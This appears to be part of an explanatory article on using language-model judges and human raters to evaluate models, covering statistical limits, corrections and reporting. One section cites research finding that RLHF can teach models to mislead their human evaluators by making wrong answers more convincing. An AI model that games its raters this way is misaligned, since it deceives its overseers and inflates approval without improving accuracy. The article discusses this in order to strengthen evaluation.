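A good model makes few mistakes, and a judge that is no more accurate can't find them reliably. Suppose a model gets 950 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge correctly grades 95 percent of the right answers and 95 percent of the wrong ones. It rejects 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong answers, but also 47 or 48 of the 950 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Here ρ² is about 0.45, so the labels can be worth at most 1.8 times their number.

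In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, the factor usually stayed below 2 and was often much lower. With yes-or-no verdicts, it exceeded 2 only when leading models judged the far weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain verdict helped, but not enough to exceed the limit for models better than the judge.

Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes only a tenth as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. But few of the tasks that developers need human raters for are like this. A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any saving, because 85 percent agreement still allows a bias of up to 15 points in either direction.

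### What a judge-based result should report

Many published results give a judge's raw score with no correction or margin of error. In recent guidance, Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend a margin that covers uncertainty from both the test answers and the labeled ones, as does Fiedler. Fiedler also recommends reporting the number of labels, whose answers they covered, and the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) for each model. If TPR − FPR is small or differs between the models, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the best number.

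For example, the shop could report that the judge accepted 92 percent of 10,000 replies, that experts labeled 400 others chosen at random, and that the corrected accuracy is 79.6 percent, plus or minus 3.6 points. It would also report that the judge accepted 97 percent of the right replies and 67 percent of the wrong ones, so readers can see that the judge is a poor guide to the next version of the model.

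*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the error rates into the estimate from the start and can let them differ between kinds of answers. This may help if a judge is reliable on questions about delivery but not on questions about refunds.

Human labels can also show whether to correct for a feature such as length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that a length correction helped when extra words added no content, but hurt on a set of news summaries where people had tended to give longer summaries higher scores.

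### Can people be the gold standard?

Human raters can also accept polished mistakes. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) showed in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that reinforcement learning from human feedback can teach models to mislead the people who evaluate them. Human approval can therefore be circular in the same way as a model judge's approval. Suppose 80 percent of replies are right, and the shop's raters accept 95 percent of the right replies and 10 percent of the wrong ones. If training makes the wrong replies more convincing, so that raters accept 30 percent of them, the approval rate rises from 78 to 82 percent without any improvement in accuracy.

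This is a good reason to give raters the means to check an answer, but not to go back to a model judge. The shop's raters need the return policy, the order date and enough time to compare them. They should not be the people whose preferences were used to train the model. The shop can test its raters by slipping in some polished replies it knows are wrong and counting how many they accept.

| Source of the labels | Works well for | Main weakness |
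|---|---|---|
| Executed tests | code, calculations and facts a program can look up | they miss anything the tests don't cover |
| Expert panels with time and reference material | advice, policy questions and long documents | they are expensive, and the experts may disagree |
| Raters with little time | tone, clarity and obvious faults | they are easier to fool with a polished mistake |

The shop could use all three. A program can check whether the refund decision fits the order date, experts can read a sample for errors that the program misses, and ordinary customers can say which replies they find pleasant. The shop should report these results separately, because in a single average, better scores for tone could offset a fall in accuracy.

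Expert disagreement is harder to deal with. *EuroExec* (2026), which used experts to evaluate models on business decisions, acknowledges that a different group of experts would produce different numbers. Adding new models is also difficult, because the original experts may no longer be available. A new panel can rate some of the old answers along with the new ones, so that the same standard applies to old and new models. If experts still disagree about what makes a good answer after discussing it, the result is a preference, and the developer should report how they split instead of presenting a majority vote as the truth.

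Human labels are also slow and expensive to collect, as *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out, particularly when a developer wants to evaluate a model continuously during training. Lambert roughly estimates that a human comparison costs a dollar or more, so 1,070 would cost at least about $1,000. Experts who spent ten minutes on each would need about 180 hours. A model judge no more accurate than the model under test could cut that to 90 hours at best. A developer who only wants to rule out large errors, and can accept a margin of 5 points, needs about 385 comparisons. Those would take the experts 64 hours without a judge.
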